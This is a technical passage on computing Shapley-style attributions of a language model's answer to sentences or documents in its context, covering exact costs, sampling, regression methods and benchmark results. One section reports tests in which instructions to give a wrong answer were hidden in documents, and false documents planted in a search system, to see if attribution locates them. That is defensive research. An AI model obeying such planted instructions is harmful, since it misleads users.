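Cutting A in half raises its total from 2 bits to 2.5, because the Shapley value divides each Harsanyi dividend equally among the players involved. A gets half of the 3 bits of synergy with B when it is whole, but two thirds when it is cut in two, because its pieces are then two of the three players sharing those bits.

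Sentence boundaries are partly a matter of style. A writer could combine A and B as "Clara Webb, who was born in Norway, designed the Alder Bridge." If the combined sentence had the same effect on the model as the two separate ones, C's score would fall from 1 bit to 1/2 bit, although neither C nor the facts had changed. It is therefore risky to compare the scores of sentences from two documents if one author writes long sentences and the other writes short ones.

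The Owen value is useful for scoring parts of a sentence. If we group the parts by sentence, the scores within each sentence add up to its ordinary Shapley value, so the halves of A would get 1 bit each. However, the choice of sentences as the unit is still arbitrary.

Grammar offers a less arbitrary structure within a sentence. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) scores the words of a single sentence by their effect on the probability of the next token. It uses a dependency tree, which puts the main word of the sentence, usually the verb, at the top and the words that depend on it below. A permitted coalition contains every word down to some level and any selection of words from the next level. A word's score is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions to the permitted coalitions from its own level and higher levels. This restriction rules out many of the broken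 sentences that ordinary deletion produces.

Amara and colleagues' method doesn't satisfy efficiency, and it satisfies symmetry only between words on the same level. They accept this because the axioms don't guarantee that scores will identify the most useful words. They say efficiency fails because adding a word can lower the probability of the predicted token. This can't be the reason, since Shapley values are efficient for every value function, including those that sometimes fall when a word is added.

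The choice and weighting of coalitions can break the efficiency and symmetry axioms. Take a verb and one word that depends on it, worth 0 separately and 1 together. The verb can join only the empty coalition, so it scores 0. The other word can join either the empty coalition or the verb, so it scores 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1/2 instead of 1, and the two words score differently even though they are interchangeable.

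A method could respect grammar and still be efficient if it restricted the orders in which words join, because any average over joining orders keeps the total the same. If the verb always had to come first, it would get 0 and the other word would get 1. The Owen value restricts joining orders using groups of sentences.

Amara and colleagues tested their scores by keeping the top-ranked half of each sentence's words and measuring how much the combined probability of the ten most likely next tokens dropped. A smaller drop means the method kept more of the words that mattered. The ranges below cover three sets of sentences.

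| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxShap | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.36 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.58 |

SyntaxShap did better than sampled Shapley values on Mistral 7B but worse on GPT-2. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because the sampled Shapley values did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Good estimates of a word's effect should beat a random ranking, so something may have gone wrong with the sampling or the test.

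SyntaxShap doesn't apply directly to a context of many sentences, since each sentence has its own tree. Amara and colleagues suggest processing the trees in parallel but acknowledge that this might lose the connections between sentences. In the bridge example, the lost connection would be the one between A and B, which accounts for 3 of the 4 bits.

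## The cost of computing the values exactly

Each extra piece of text doubles the number of coalitions, however we divide the text. The Shapley values of $n$ sentences depend on the values of all $2^n$ coalitions, and computing each coalition's value takes a forward pass. The times below assume that each pass takes 0.1 seconds and that passes run one at a time.

| Sentences | Coalitions | Time for Shapley values | Time for leave-one-out |
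|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.7 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 3.4 years | 3.1 seconds |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 13.6 years | 3.3 seconds |

The last row is for a news article of average length in the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. Their Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, and the number of coalitions for a text of that length has 50 digits.

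These times also assume that we cache each coalition's value, as Naudot and colleagues do. Computing every sentence's score from scratch would take $n \cdot 2^n$ passes, which for 20 sentences is about 21 million, or 24 days. Once the values are stored, a laptop can do the remaining ten million or so subtractions and the weighted sum in seconds.

### Why every coalition matters

Collecting the terms of the Shapley formula by coalition gives

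$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,v(S).$$

Suppose a method never runs the model on some coalition $T$. It then returns the same scores for any two value functions that differ only at $T$. The true scores differ because none of the weights is zero, so the method is wrong for at least one of the two functions.

In the bridge example, suppose we don't compute the value of the coalition of A and B, but assume it is 4 bits, the same as for A, B and D. If the true value were 3 bits, the correct scores for A and B would be 1/12 of a bit lower than the ones we calculated, and those for C and D would be 1/12 of a bit higher. D would no longer be a null player, because adding it to the coalition of A and B would raise the value by 1 bit.

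Computing one sentence's score takes as many passes as computing all of them, because every coalition has a non-zero weight in each score. Finding out which of two sentences scores higher takes half as many, because the difference between their scores depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of them.

A single coalition usually has very little weight. In a 20-sentence context, a coalition of ten sentences has a weight of about one in 1.8 million. Skipping many coalitions may therefore do little harm if their values stay within a moderate range, so sampling can work.

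The argument assumes that $v$ could be any function and that we can learn about it only by running the model. If we knew that the value of a set of sentences was the sum of their individual values, each sentence's score would be its individual value. Someone with access to the model's weights might hope to find a shortcut in them.

### Shortcuts through the model's formula

Even a short, fully known formula for $v$ may not make the exact values easier to compute. In a weighted majority game, each player has some number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. The bridge example becomes such a game if we grade the model's output as right or wrong. If A has four votes, B and C have two each, D has one, and the quota is six, then a coalition reaches the quota only if it contains A and at least one of B and C.

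D has a vote but is still a null player. It could change the result only if the other sentences in the coalition had exactly five votes, and 4, 2 and 2 can't add up to an odd number. With many players and large numbers of votes, there may be no argument this simple. A single coalition whose result changes when a player joins proves that the player matters, but nobody has found a short proof that works for every null player. Deciding whether a player is null is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

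In a weighted majority game, adding a player to a coalition never lowers the coalition's value, so a player has a Shapley value of 0 only if it is a null player, one that never changes any coalition's value. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a player is null.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended this argument to neural networks. They showed how to turn any weighted majority game into a network that simulates it when a reference value replaces each missing input. Replacing inputs this way is close to deleting sentences, since each coalition takes one run of the model. The construction works for recurrent networks (which read a sequence one symbol at a time) that use a simple non-linear function called ReLU, and for feed-forward networks that use a smooth function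 called the sigmoid. No method can compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time in every case for either kind of network, unless P = coNP, which would also imply P = NP.

Exact values are easier to compute for some other models. A weighted automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it updates its state only by multiplying it by a matrix. Marzouk and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for these automata. Polynomial-time algorithms also exist for decision trees and for groups of trees whose outputs are summed, because additivity lets us score each tree separately and add the scores. If the trees' outputs are instead combined by majority vote, the problem becomes NP-hard.

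These results don't cover transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer can also add up votes and compare the total with a threshold, so a similar construction would probably work. But it would prove only that exact values are hard to compute for some transformers, and a model trained on ordinary text might have a structure that makes them easier to compute. The results also concern only exact values, and Marzouk and colleagues leave approximation to future work.

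In SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it, the value of a set of inputs is the model's average output over all the data that match those inputs. In an earlier paper, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that if the inputs are statistically independent, computing the SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Part of the proof follows from efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the model's actual output minus its average output. Anyone who has the scores can therefore work out the average.

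The rest of the proof shows how to recover the scores from a few averages, and the bridge example can illustrate it. Sentence D makes no difference, so we can leave it out. If we include B and C independently, each with probability $q$, A adds an average of 0 bits at $q = 0$, 9/4 bits at $q = 1/2$ and 3 bits at $q = 1$.

- At $q = 0$, A joins an empty context, so its contribution there is 0.
- At $q = 1$, A joins both B and C, so its contribution there is 3.
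- At $q = 1/2$, the four possible coalitions are equally likely, so A's four contributions sum to $4 \times 9/4 = 9$. Subtracting 0 and 3 leaves 6 for the two coalitions of one sentence.

The Shapley formula weights all coalitions of the same size equally, so these totals are enough to compute A's score, which is $0/3 + 6/6 + 3/3 = 2$ bits. In general, the number of averages needed grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

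For linear regression and decision trees, the averages and the SHAP scores are both easy to compute. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid functions, both are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. This hardness result doesn't directly apply when sentences are deleted, because the value of a coalition then takes one pass and no averaging over data. The shortcut doesn't help either, because a language model processes one context at a time, and computing an exact average over random contexts by running it would still take a pass for every coalition.

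### Making each pass cheaper

A language model can reuse computation when two inputs begin with the same text. For each token, a transformer computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If we store these results, we can start processing a new input at the first token that differs from the old one.

The model can reuse its computation from smaller coalitions, because the text of any non-empty coalition is the text of a smaller one plus one final sentence. For each coalition, it has to process only that sentence, the question and the answer. Without reuse, it would process an average of $n/2$ of the $n$ context sentences per coalition, so for 20 sentences reuse cuts the work on the context about tenfold. The total saving is smaller because the model still has to process the question and answer for every coalition.

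Batching, or running many inputs through the model at once, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. If a batch of 64 took no longer than a single pass, 20 sentences would take 27 minutes and 30 sentences would take 19 days.

Even with these speed-ups, the computing time roughly doubles with each added sentence, so a method that is $k$ times faster can handle only about $\log_2 k$ more sentences in the same time. A tenfold speed-up adds about three sentences, and a thousandfold speed-up adds about ten.

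Leave-one-out scores need far fewer passes than exact Shapley values, so large speed-ups are more useful for them. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several techniques to approximate these scores more than 300 times faster than the ordinary calculation. One of these techniques, reusing stored keys and values, should halve the computation, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster. It changed the scores only by small rounding errors.

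The rest of the speed-up comes from approximations. One is to have a smaller model compute the probability of the large model's answer. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was still 0.88. But a small model probably knows fewer facts, so it may depend on a sentence that the large model didn't need. A more careful version uses the small model only to shortlist sentences, which the large model then scores.

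Liu and colleagues also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the best paragraphs. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 in their data. But it can fail when sentences are redundant. If A, B and C were in separate paragraphs and the method kept only the top one, it would keep A's paragraph, and A would score 0 because its value alone is 0.

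Scoring groups first can also speed up Shapley-style attribution, but the resulting scores differ from Shapley values. The Owen value, which keeps the members of each group together in every order, requires only coalitions in which at most one group is partly included. For 20 sentences in five paragraphs of four, this reduces the number of coalitions from 1,048,576 to 1,152 and the computing time from 29 hours to about two minutes.

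*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combines a similar hierarchy with faster ways of running the model. For two T5-family models, scoring individual tokens in sets of ten documents took 12 to 20 hours per example on one GPU with the standard method, and about an hour or less with TextGenSHAP. For a different T5 model, the time to score whole documents fell from several minutes to under ten seconds. The standard method was itself an estimate from 100 random orders, so these speed-ups are not relative to an exact calculation.

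In this set-up, the model generates an answer for each coalition. Many coalitions lead to the same answer, so the method first checks in a single run whether the model would repeat an earlier one. If not, the model generates the new answer token by token. This gives the same outputs as ordinary generation, but it saves no computation when we only measure the probability of a fixed answer. The document-level speed-up requires a model that encodes each passage separately, so that each encoding can be computed once and reused in any combination. In most current language models, a passage's encoding depends on the passages before it, so it can't be reused this way.

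| Technique | Work | Does it preserve the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing keys and values | *AttriBoT* | yes, apart from rounding |
| Checking answers already given | *TextGenSHAP* | yes |
| Encoding each passage once | *TextGenSHAP* | yes, if the model encodes passages separately |
| Using a smaller model | *AttriBoT* | no |
| Scoring groups first and dropping the weakest | both | no |

### Exact calculations in practice

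Published exact calculations for language models have involved few players. Naudot and colleagues used up to ten symptoms as players, which make 1,024 coalitions. In *RAG-E*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) treated whole documents as the players and gave six as an example of a manageable number, since all 64 coalitions fit in one batch. They computed exact values for sets of five documents, on 200 questions, to check their approximations.

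Their main experiments used ten documents per question and estimated the Shapley values. Exact values would have taken 1,024 passes per question, one of the two datasets alone had 133 questions, and the researchers tested two models with the documents in several orders. They wanted to know whether the language model relied on the documents the search system ranked highest. In 47% to 67% of cases, the search system's top document was not among the three most influential for the answer. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen 70% of the time, so at the upper end the search ranking was almost unrelated to which documents the model used.

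Randl and colleagues also used the five-document trials to compare exact Shapley values with estimates. For each set of scores, they masked the text in order of importance, then in reverse order, and measured the difference between the two effects on the model's output. On a scale where higher is better and 1 is the theoretical maximum, the exact values scored 0.72, estimates based on 20 of the 32 coalitions scored 0.71, and estimates based on only ten scored about 0.65.

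## Estimating the values by sampling and regression

Randl and colleagues' estimates were close to the exact values, but they used 20 of only 32 possible coalitions. For a 20-sentence text, the same share would be about 655,000 coalitions. Longer contexts require methods that use a few dozen to a few thousand model runs.

### Averaging over random orders

The Shapley value is a mean over all orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. *Shapley Context Pruning* uses the standard algorithm, permutation sampling:

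1. Draw an order of the sentences at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Start with no context and add the sentences in that order, computing $v$ after each addition.
3. Credit each sentence with the change in $v$ when it joined.
4. Repeat this for $M$ orders and average each sentence's credits.

Evaluating one order of the $n$ sentences takes $n$ model runs and gives one marginal contribution for each sentence. If the order is drawn uniformly at random, a sentence's expected contribution is its mean contribution over all orders, which is its Shapley value. The average over $M$ sampled orders is therefore an unbiased estimate for any $M$.

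The estimates satisfy efficiency exactly for any sample size, because the gains in every order sum to $v(N)$. If the sample consisted of the orders (A, B, C, D) and (B, A, C, D), the estimates would be 1.5 bits for A, 2.5 bits for B and 0 each for C and D. They sum to the correct 4 bits, but C should have 1 bit.

### How many orders are enough

Suppose $v$ lies between 0 and 1, as it would if it were a grade. Each marginal contribution $X$ of sentence $i$ then lies between −1 and 1. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding states that for any such variable with mean $\phi_i$, and any $\lambda > 0$, the average of $e^{\lambda(X-\phi_i)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/2}$. If the estimate from $M$ independent orders is too high by at least $t$, the product of these $M$ exponentials is at least $e^{\lambda M t}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most

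$$e^{M\lambda^2/2 \,-\, \lambda M t},$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = t$, where it equals $e^{-Mt^2/2}$. Doubling this covers estimates that are too low, and multiplying by $n$ covers all the sentences at once:

$$P(\text{some score is off by } t \text{ or more}) \le 2n\,e^{-Mt^2/2}.$$

To keep this below $\delta$, we need

$$M \ge \frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{t^2}.$$

For 20 sentences, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound requires 5,348 orders, or about 107,000 evaluations. At 0.1 seconds each, these take three hours, compared with 29 hours for the exact calculation. For 166 sentences, the bound requires only a third more orders, because the number of orders grows logarithmically with the number of sentences. But each order needs more evaluations, so the total rises to about 1.2 million.

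In practice, far fewer orders are often enough. If adding a sentence never lowers $v$, the contributions lie between 0 and 1, and the same argument gives a quarter as many orders, 1,337. The bound also allows for contributions that jump between the two extremes, but real ones usually vary less. In the bridge example, measured as a share of the 4-bit total, the contributions of A, B and C have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and D's never vary. A normal approximation then gives about 290 orders, compared with about 4,060 from the bound for four sentences. This example has only sixteen coalitions, so its values can be computed exactly without sampling. In a long text where most sentences hardly matter, most of the scores converge after relatively few orders.

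A user who only wants to know which sentences are in the top five can also accept larger errors. The estimated top five are certain to be correct if every error is less than half the gap between the fifth and sixth scores. If that gap is 0.2, this again takes 1,337 orders for 20 sentences.

*Shapley Context Pruning* uses 50 orders for contexts of around ten sentences. With that many orders, the bound only guarantees that errors stay below 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting rankings were still useful, but the paper recommends using more orders. In one of its tests, the method needed about 400 orders to keep a larger share of the relevant sentences than exact leave-one-out did. Each evaluation there runs a small network, so 400 orders take much less compute than they would with a language model.

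### Shapley values from a regression

Suppose we predict the value of each coalition by adding up a fixed weight $w_i$ for each sentence in it. If the sentences interact, no weights can be right for every coalition, but we can choose those with the smallest squared errors. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced as part of SHAP, does this. It requires the weights to sum to $v(N)$, and it multiplies the squared error for every other non-empty coalition by

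$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

If the fit covers all coalitions, the best weights are exactly the Shapley values. To see why, take two sentences $i$ and $j$. At the best fit, moving a little weight from one to the other can't reduce the error. This shift doesn't affect predictions for coalitions that contain both sentences or neither. The others come in pairs, $T \cup \{i\}$ and $T \cup \{j\}$, and the condition for the best fit is

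$$\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \pi(T\cup\{i\})\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) - (w_i - w_j)\bigr] = 0.$$

So $w_i - w_j$ is a weighted average of how much more $i$ adds than $j$ to the same set $T$. Each $T$ is weighted in proportion to $|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!$, as in the formula for the difference between two Shapley values. The fitted weights therefore differ from each other by the same amounts as the Shapley values do. Both also sum to $v(N)$, so they are equal.

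With only A, B and C, all six coalitions in the fit have the same weight, 1/3. The best-fitting coefficients are 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C.

| Coalition | Value in bits | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A, C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The predictions are poor because a sum can't represent the fact that A is useless alone, but the weights are still the correct Shapley values. KernelSHAP doesn't require a good linear fit, though a worse fit makes the estimates noisier when they come from only a sample of coalitions.

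The usual method draws coalitions with probability proportional to $\pi$, which favours very small and very large ones. With 20 sentences, a coalition of one sentence comes up about five times as often as a coalition of ten.

Leverage SHAP, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter introduced in 2024, instead draws coalitions according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly one data point can influence a regression's fit. In KernelSHAP's regression, the leverage of a coalition of size $s$ is $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so every size from 1 to $n-1$ is equally likely. The method then reweights the sampled coalitions so that the fit still estimates the Shapley values. Musco and Witter proved that on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations are enough for a fit nearly as good as one to all the coalitions. The scores can still be inaccurate if the linear fit to all coalitions is poor.

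### ContextCite and the Banzhaf value

The method in *ContextCite* also fits a linear model, but with different coalitions and a different scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with probability 1/2 and independently of the others. They call the resulting text an ablation, and mostly use 32 to 256 of them.
2. For each ablation, compute the probability of the original response, or of one statement in it.
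3. Convert the probability to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model with Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This pulls all the weights towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

With the penalty, the regression can use fewer ablations than there are sentences. If only $k$ of $n$ sentences matter, it needs on the order of $k \log n$ ablations. In one example, a context about Antarctica had 98 sentences, and 32 ablations were enough to find the two that were mainly responsible for the answer.

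Without the penalty, this procedure would estimate Banzhaf values. Each sentence is included independently of the others, so the best-fitting weight for a sentence is the average value of the coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. This difference equals the sentence's average marginal contribution when all coalitions are weighted equally. In the bridge example, the difference is 2.25 bits for A and 1.25 bits each for B and C.

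These scores sum to 4.75 bits, although the full context is worth 4. The fitted model has a constant term of −0.5, so it predicts 4.25 bits for the full context, which is also too high. KernelSHAP avoids this by requiring the weights to sum to the context's total value.

ContextCite's scores are therefore not Shapley values. They differ in the weighting of coalitions, in the penalty and, if $v$ is measured in bits, in the use of log-odds. More ablations would make the scores more stable but wouldn't make them Shapley values.

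### Two ways to test the scores

Most studies can't compute exact Shapley values for long texts, so they test whether the scores predict the effects of deleting sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two such tests. The first measures the top-$k$ log-probability drop, which is how far the log-probability of the response falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences are deleted together. A larger drop indicates better scores.

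The second, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted effects of random ablations and the actual probabilities of the response. The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sentences that remain in it. A correlation of 1 means that these sums put all the ablations in the right order.

Both tests measure something other than agreement with the Shapley value. In the bridge example, deleting the top two sentences by Shapley value, A and either B or C, lowers the log-probability by 3 bits, but deleting B and C lowers it by 4. Even exact Shapley values do not identify the most damaging pair, because they split the credit for the birthplace between its two copies. The next table gives the second test's result over all the coalitions.

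| Scores | A | B | C | D | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Banzhaf value | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.83 |

The Banzhaf value does best here, which makes sense because it is fitted to coalitions drawn the same way as the test coalitions. ContextCite has the same advantage.

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both tests to responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, another small model, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite consistently matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. The attention scores came close to ContextCite's results on Llama but did badly on Phi. More ablations could improve ContextCite's results.

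When Llama-3-8B answered questions again from only the highest-scoring sentences, its answers became more accurate on average. This works when the model had found the right sentences but misread them among the irrelevant ones, but it can't help if the model had used the wrong sentences.

ContextCite predicted the effects of ablations less accurately when the parts were single words rather than sentences. The researchers suggest that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, and that a response may depend on many words at once. They also expect the linear model to fail when many sentences repeat the same information, since only deleting all of them would change the response. They recommend leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their effects. This check is worth doing with any of these methods and takes only a few extra runs.

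In one comparison, the sentences ranked highest using KernelSHAP's weighting had smaller effects than those ranked highest using the researchers' own weighting, especially with few ablations. Later comparisons don't all agree.

### Choosing the next coalition from the results so far

All the methods above choose their coalitions without using earlier results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) uses each result to guide the next choice. In a multi-armed bandit problem, one repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and must balance trying uncertain options against using those that look best.

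Here the reward is the average log-probability per token of the original response. The algorithm assumes that the reward is the sum of the weights of the sentences shown, plus noise, and it keeps a probability distribution over the weights. In each round, it draws one set of weights from the distribution, shows the model the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, and uses the reward to update the distribution. Sentences that seem useless soon appear less often, but those with uncertain weights are still sometimes included. The scores are the average weights under the final distribution.

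These aren't Shapley values either, because when sentences interact, the best linear fit depends on which coalitions the algorithm visits. The algorithm is biased toward coalitions that make the response likely. Its advantage is speed. The table shows how much the average log-probability falls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, after deleting the top three or five sentences. SHAP in the table means KernelSHAP.

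| Runs of the model | Bandit, top 3 | SHAP, top 3 | Bandit, top 5 | SHAP, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

The bandit is far ahead at 20 runs, but SHAP overtakes it at 100. When Pan and colleagues instead compared the wording of newly generated responses, the bandit stayed slightly ahead even at 100. They acknowledge that SHAP and ContextCite may be better when compute isn't a constraint. With 40 runs for each method, human annotators had marked the bandit's top sentence as supporting the answer in 78% of 200 cases, compared with 68% for SHAP's.

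In the same experiments, SHAP usually beat ContextCite at 40 runs, contrary to the 2024 result. This may be partly because SHAP and the bandit estimated effects on log-probability, which the main test also measured, while ContextCite estimated effects on log-odds.

### Searching by groups

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model runs by scoring groups of neighbouring texts before single texts. To find the $K$ most important texts, they split the context in half and keep halving the resulting groups until there are more than $K$. They score each group, for example by permutation sampling with the groups as players, and keep the $K$ highest-scoring groups. They then halve those groups and repeat the scoring and selection until every remaining group is a single text.

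With 200 texts and $K = 5$, the first round has 8 groups, and each of the five later rounds has at most 10. One random order per round takes at most 58 runs in total, compared with 200 for one order of the individual texts.

Discarding a group removes it from later calculations, which can change the ranking of the remaining sentences. Suppose we want the single most important sentence about the bridge. The first round compares A and B with C and D. A and B score 3.5 bits together and C and D score 0.5, so the search discards C and D. Without C, A scores 1.5 bits in the second round and B scores 2.5. The search returns B, although A has the highest Shapley value in the full context.

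Wang and colleagues also change the average. They argue that most marginal contributions are uninformative, since a sentence may help only when its partner is present, so they average only the largest fifth. In the bridge example, this would give 3 bits to A and 3.5 each to B and C, for a total of 10. Their method makes important sentences stand out, but it no longer satisfies efficiency, and it reverses the ranking of A and B.

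The method was tested on long documents in which an instruction to give a wrong answer had been hidden in five places. The documents were split into 100-word passages, and the task was to find the passages that contained the instruction. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained it. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 to 0.98 | 4 to 5 |
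| TracLLM | 0.94 to 0.98 | 359 to 645 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 to 0.90 | 362 to 648 |
| Permutation sampling, 5 orders | 0.68 to 0.79 | 418 to 1,043 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 to 0.21 | 182 to 464 |

Showing the model one passage at a time and measuring the probability of the wrong answer did about as well as TracLLM, with about a hundredth of the computation. On a second set of attacks, which planted false documents in a search system, TracLLM did only 2 or 3 percentage points better. In both sets, a single planted text is usually enough to produce the wrong answer, so there is little synergy. Leave-one-out fails because deleting one of five planted instructions leaves four that can still produce the wrong answer. A harder test would use texts that produce the wrong answer only together. Sentence A, for instance, would score 0 if it were shown to the model alone.

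### Exact values and estimates compared on ten documents

None of these tests measures how close an estimate is to the true Shapley value. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) could measure this in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* because they used only ten documents per question, which make 1,024 coalitions. They took 100 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and 100 from Natural Questions, which uses Google searches. For each question, five documents were relevant, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was unrelated. The value function was the log-probability of the model's original response. They ran three small models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families.

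They compared the exact values with leave-one-out scores and with four estimates, each based on 32, 64 or 100 coalitions:

- KernelSHAP
- ContextCite
- TMC-Shapley, which is permutation sampling that can stop partway through an order to save runs
- Beta Shapley, which averages marginal contributions but draws the coalition sizes from a beta distribution.

KernelSHAP came closest to the exact values, followed by ContextCite. With 100 coalitions, about a tenth of the total, the estimates from both methods had a correlation above 0.95 with the exact values. Both methods ordered more than 85% of document pairs correctly on BioASQ and more than 80% on Natural Questions. Most methods identified the document with the highest Shapley value at least about 80% of the time.

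TMC-Shapley was less accurate, which is unsurprising because 100 runs cover only about ten full orders of ten documents. Beta Shapley hardly improved with more runs and sometimes got worse, probably because it estimates a different quantity. The expected marginal contribution equals the Shapley value only when all coalition sizes are equally likely, and a beta distribution generally favours some sizes.

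Nematov and colleagues then tried every set of $k$ documents to find the one whose removal lowered the log-probability most. They measured how many of the documents in that set were in each method's top $k$. The table shows the results for $k = 3$ on Natural Questions, where a random choice would score 0.30.

| Method | Qwen | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
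| KernelSHAP, 32 coalitions | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| KernelSHAP, 100 coalitions | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ContextCite, 32 coalitions | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ContextCite, 100 coalitions | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| TMC-Shapley, 100 coalitions | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Beta Shapley, 100 coalitions | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The exact values missed more than a fifth of the documents, and ContextCite slightly outperformed them on Qwen. The exact values can still be correct, because the set of documents whose removal does the most damage need not be the ones with the highest Shapley values, as with the two copies of the birthplace. Nematov and colleagues also attribute the misses to dependencies between documents.

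Their last experiment examined such dependencies directly. For each of three cases, they wrote 20 sets of documents about invented places and people, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each set had two useful documents, placed first, and eight useless ones. They attributed the response, swapped the two useful documents, and attributed the new response.

In the redundant case, two documents describe the same greeting in the land of Blimpton, one as "touching elbows" and the other as an "elbow-touch greeting". Whichever came first got the higher score, which the researchers call position bias. But the model's response also repeated the wording of whichever document came first, and the value function measures the probability of that exact wording. The first document may therefore have scored higher because it supplied the words. Keeping the response fixed while swapping the documents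 could separate the two explanations.

In the complementary case, each document supplies a different half of the answer, and all the methods ranked both highly. Nematov and colleagues point out that the scores for complementary documents look much like those for duplicates. The pair's Harsanyi dividend distinguishes the two cases, because it is clearly negative for duplicates and near zero for complementary documents. Running the model on each document alone and on both together is enough to check this.

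In the synergistic case, the question is what salary the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon earns. One document names the actor, Lyra Vael, and the other gives her salary. The document with the salary consistently scored much higher, whichever came first, and the same pattern held on average for all three models. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the document that names the actor, since the question can't be answered without it.

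The bridge example without sentence C shows the same pattern, with exact values of 1.5 bits for the designer's name and 2.5 bits for her birthplace. The birthplace has the higher value because it makes "Norway" more likely even when nothing connects Webb to the bridge. A document that states a salary of 50 million Credits probably also makes that figure more likely on its own. If neither document changed the answer's probability without the other, as the researchers intended, their Shapley values would be equal by symmetry.

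## Simpler value functions that make the calculation cheap

Sampling and regression reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate, but each remaining coalition still requires a run of the language model. Replacing the model's $v$ with a value function that takes little computation avoids these runs. The results are still Shapley values, but of a different game, so they may not describe the language model at all.

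### The best support for each key point

Search engines increasingly write answers from web pages that fewer people then visit. The researchers behind *MaxShapley* want a fair way to pay the publishers of those pages. Their method needs only the question, the finished answer and the sources. It works in three steps:

1. A judge model splits the answer into key points, which are the pieces of information behind it, and removes repeats.
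2. The judge gives each source a support score from 0 to 1 for each key point. A score of 1 means that the source contains everything needed to support the point, and 0.3 means that it has some relevant information but lacks key details.
3. For each key point, a set of sources is worth the highest support score in the set. The value of the set is the weighted sum over all the key points.

If $s_{i,j}$ is the support that source $i$ gives key point $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that point, the value function is

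$$u(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{i,j},$$

with $u(\emptyset) = 0$. The experiments gave all key points equal weight.

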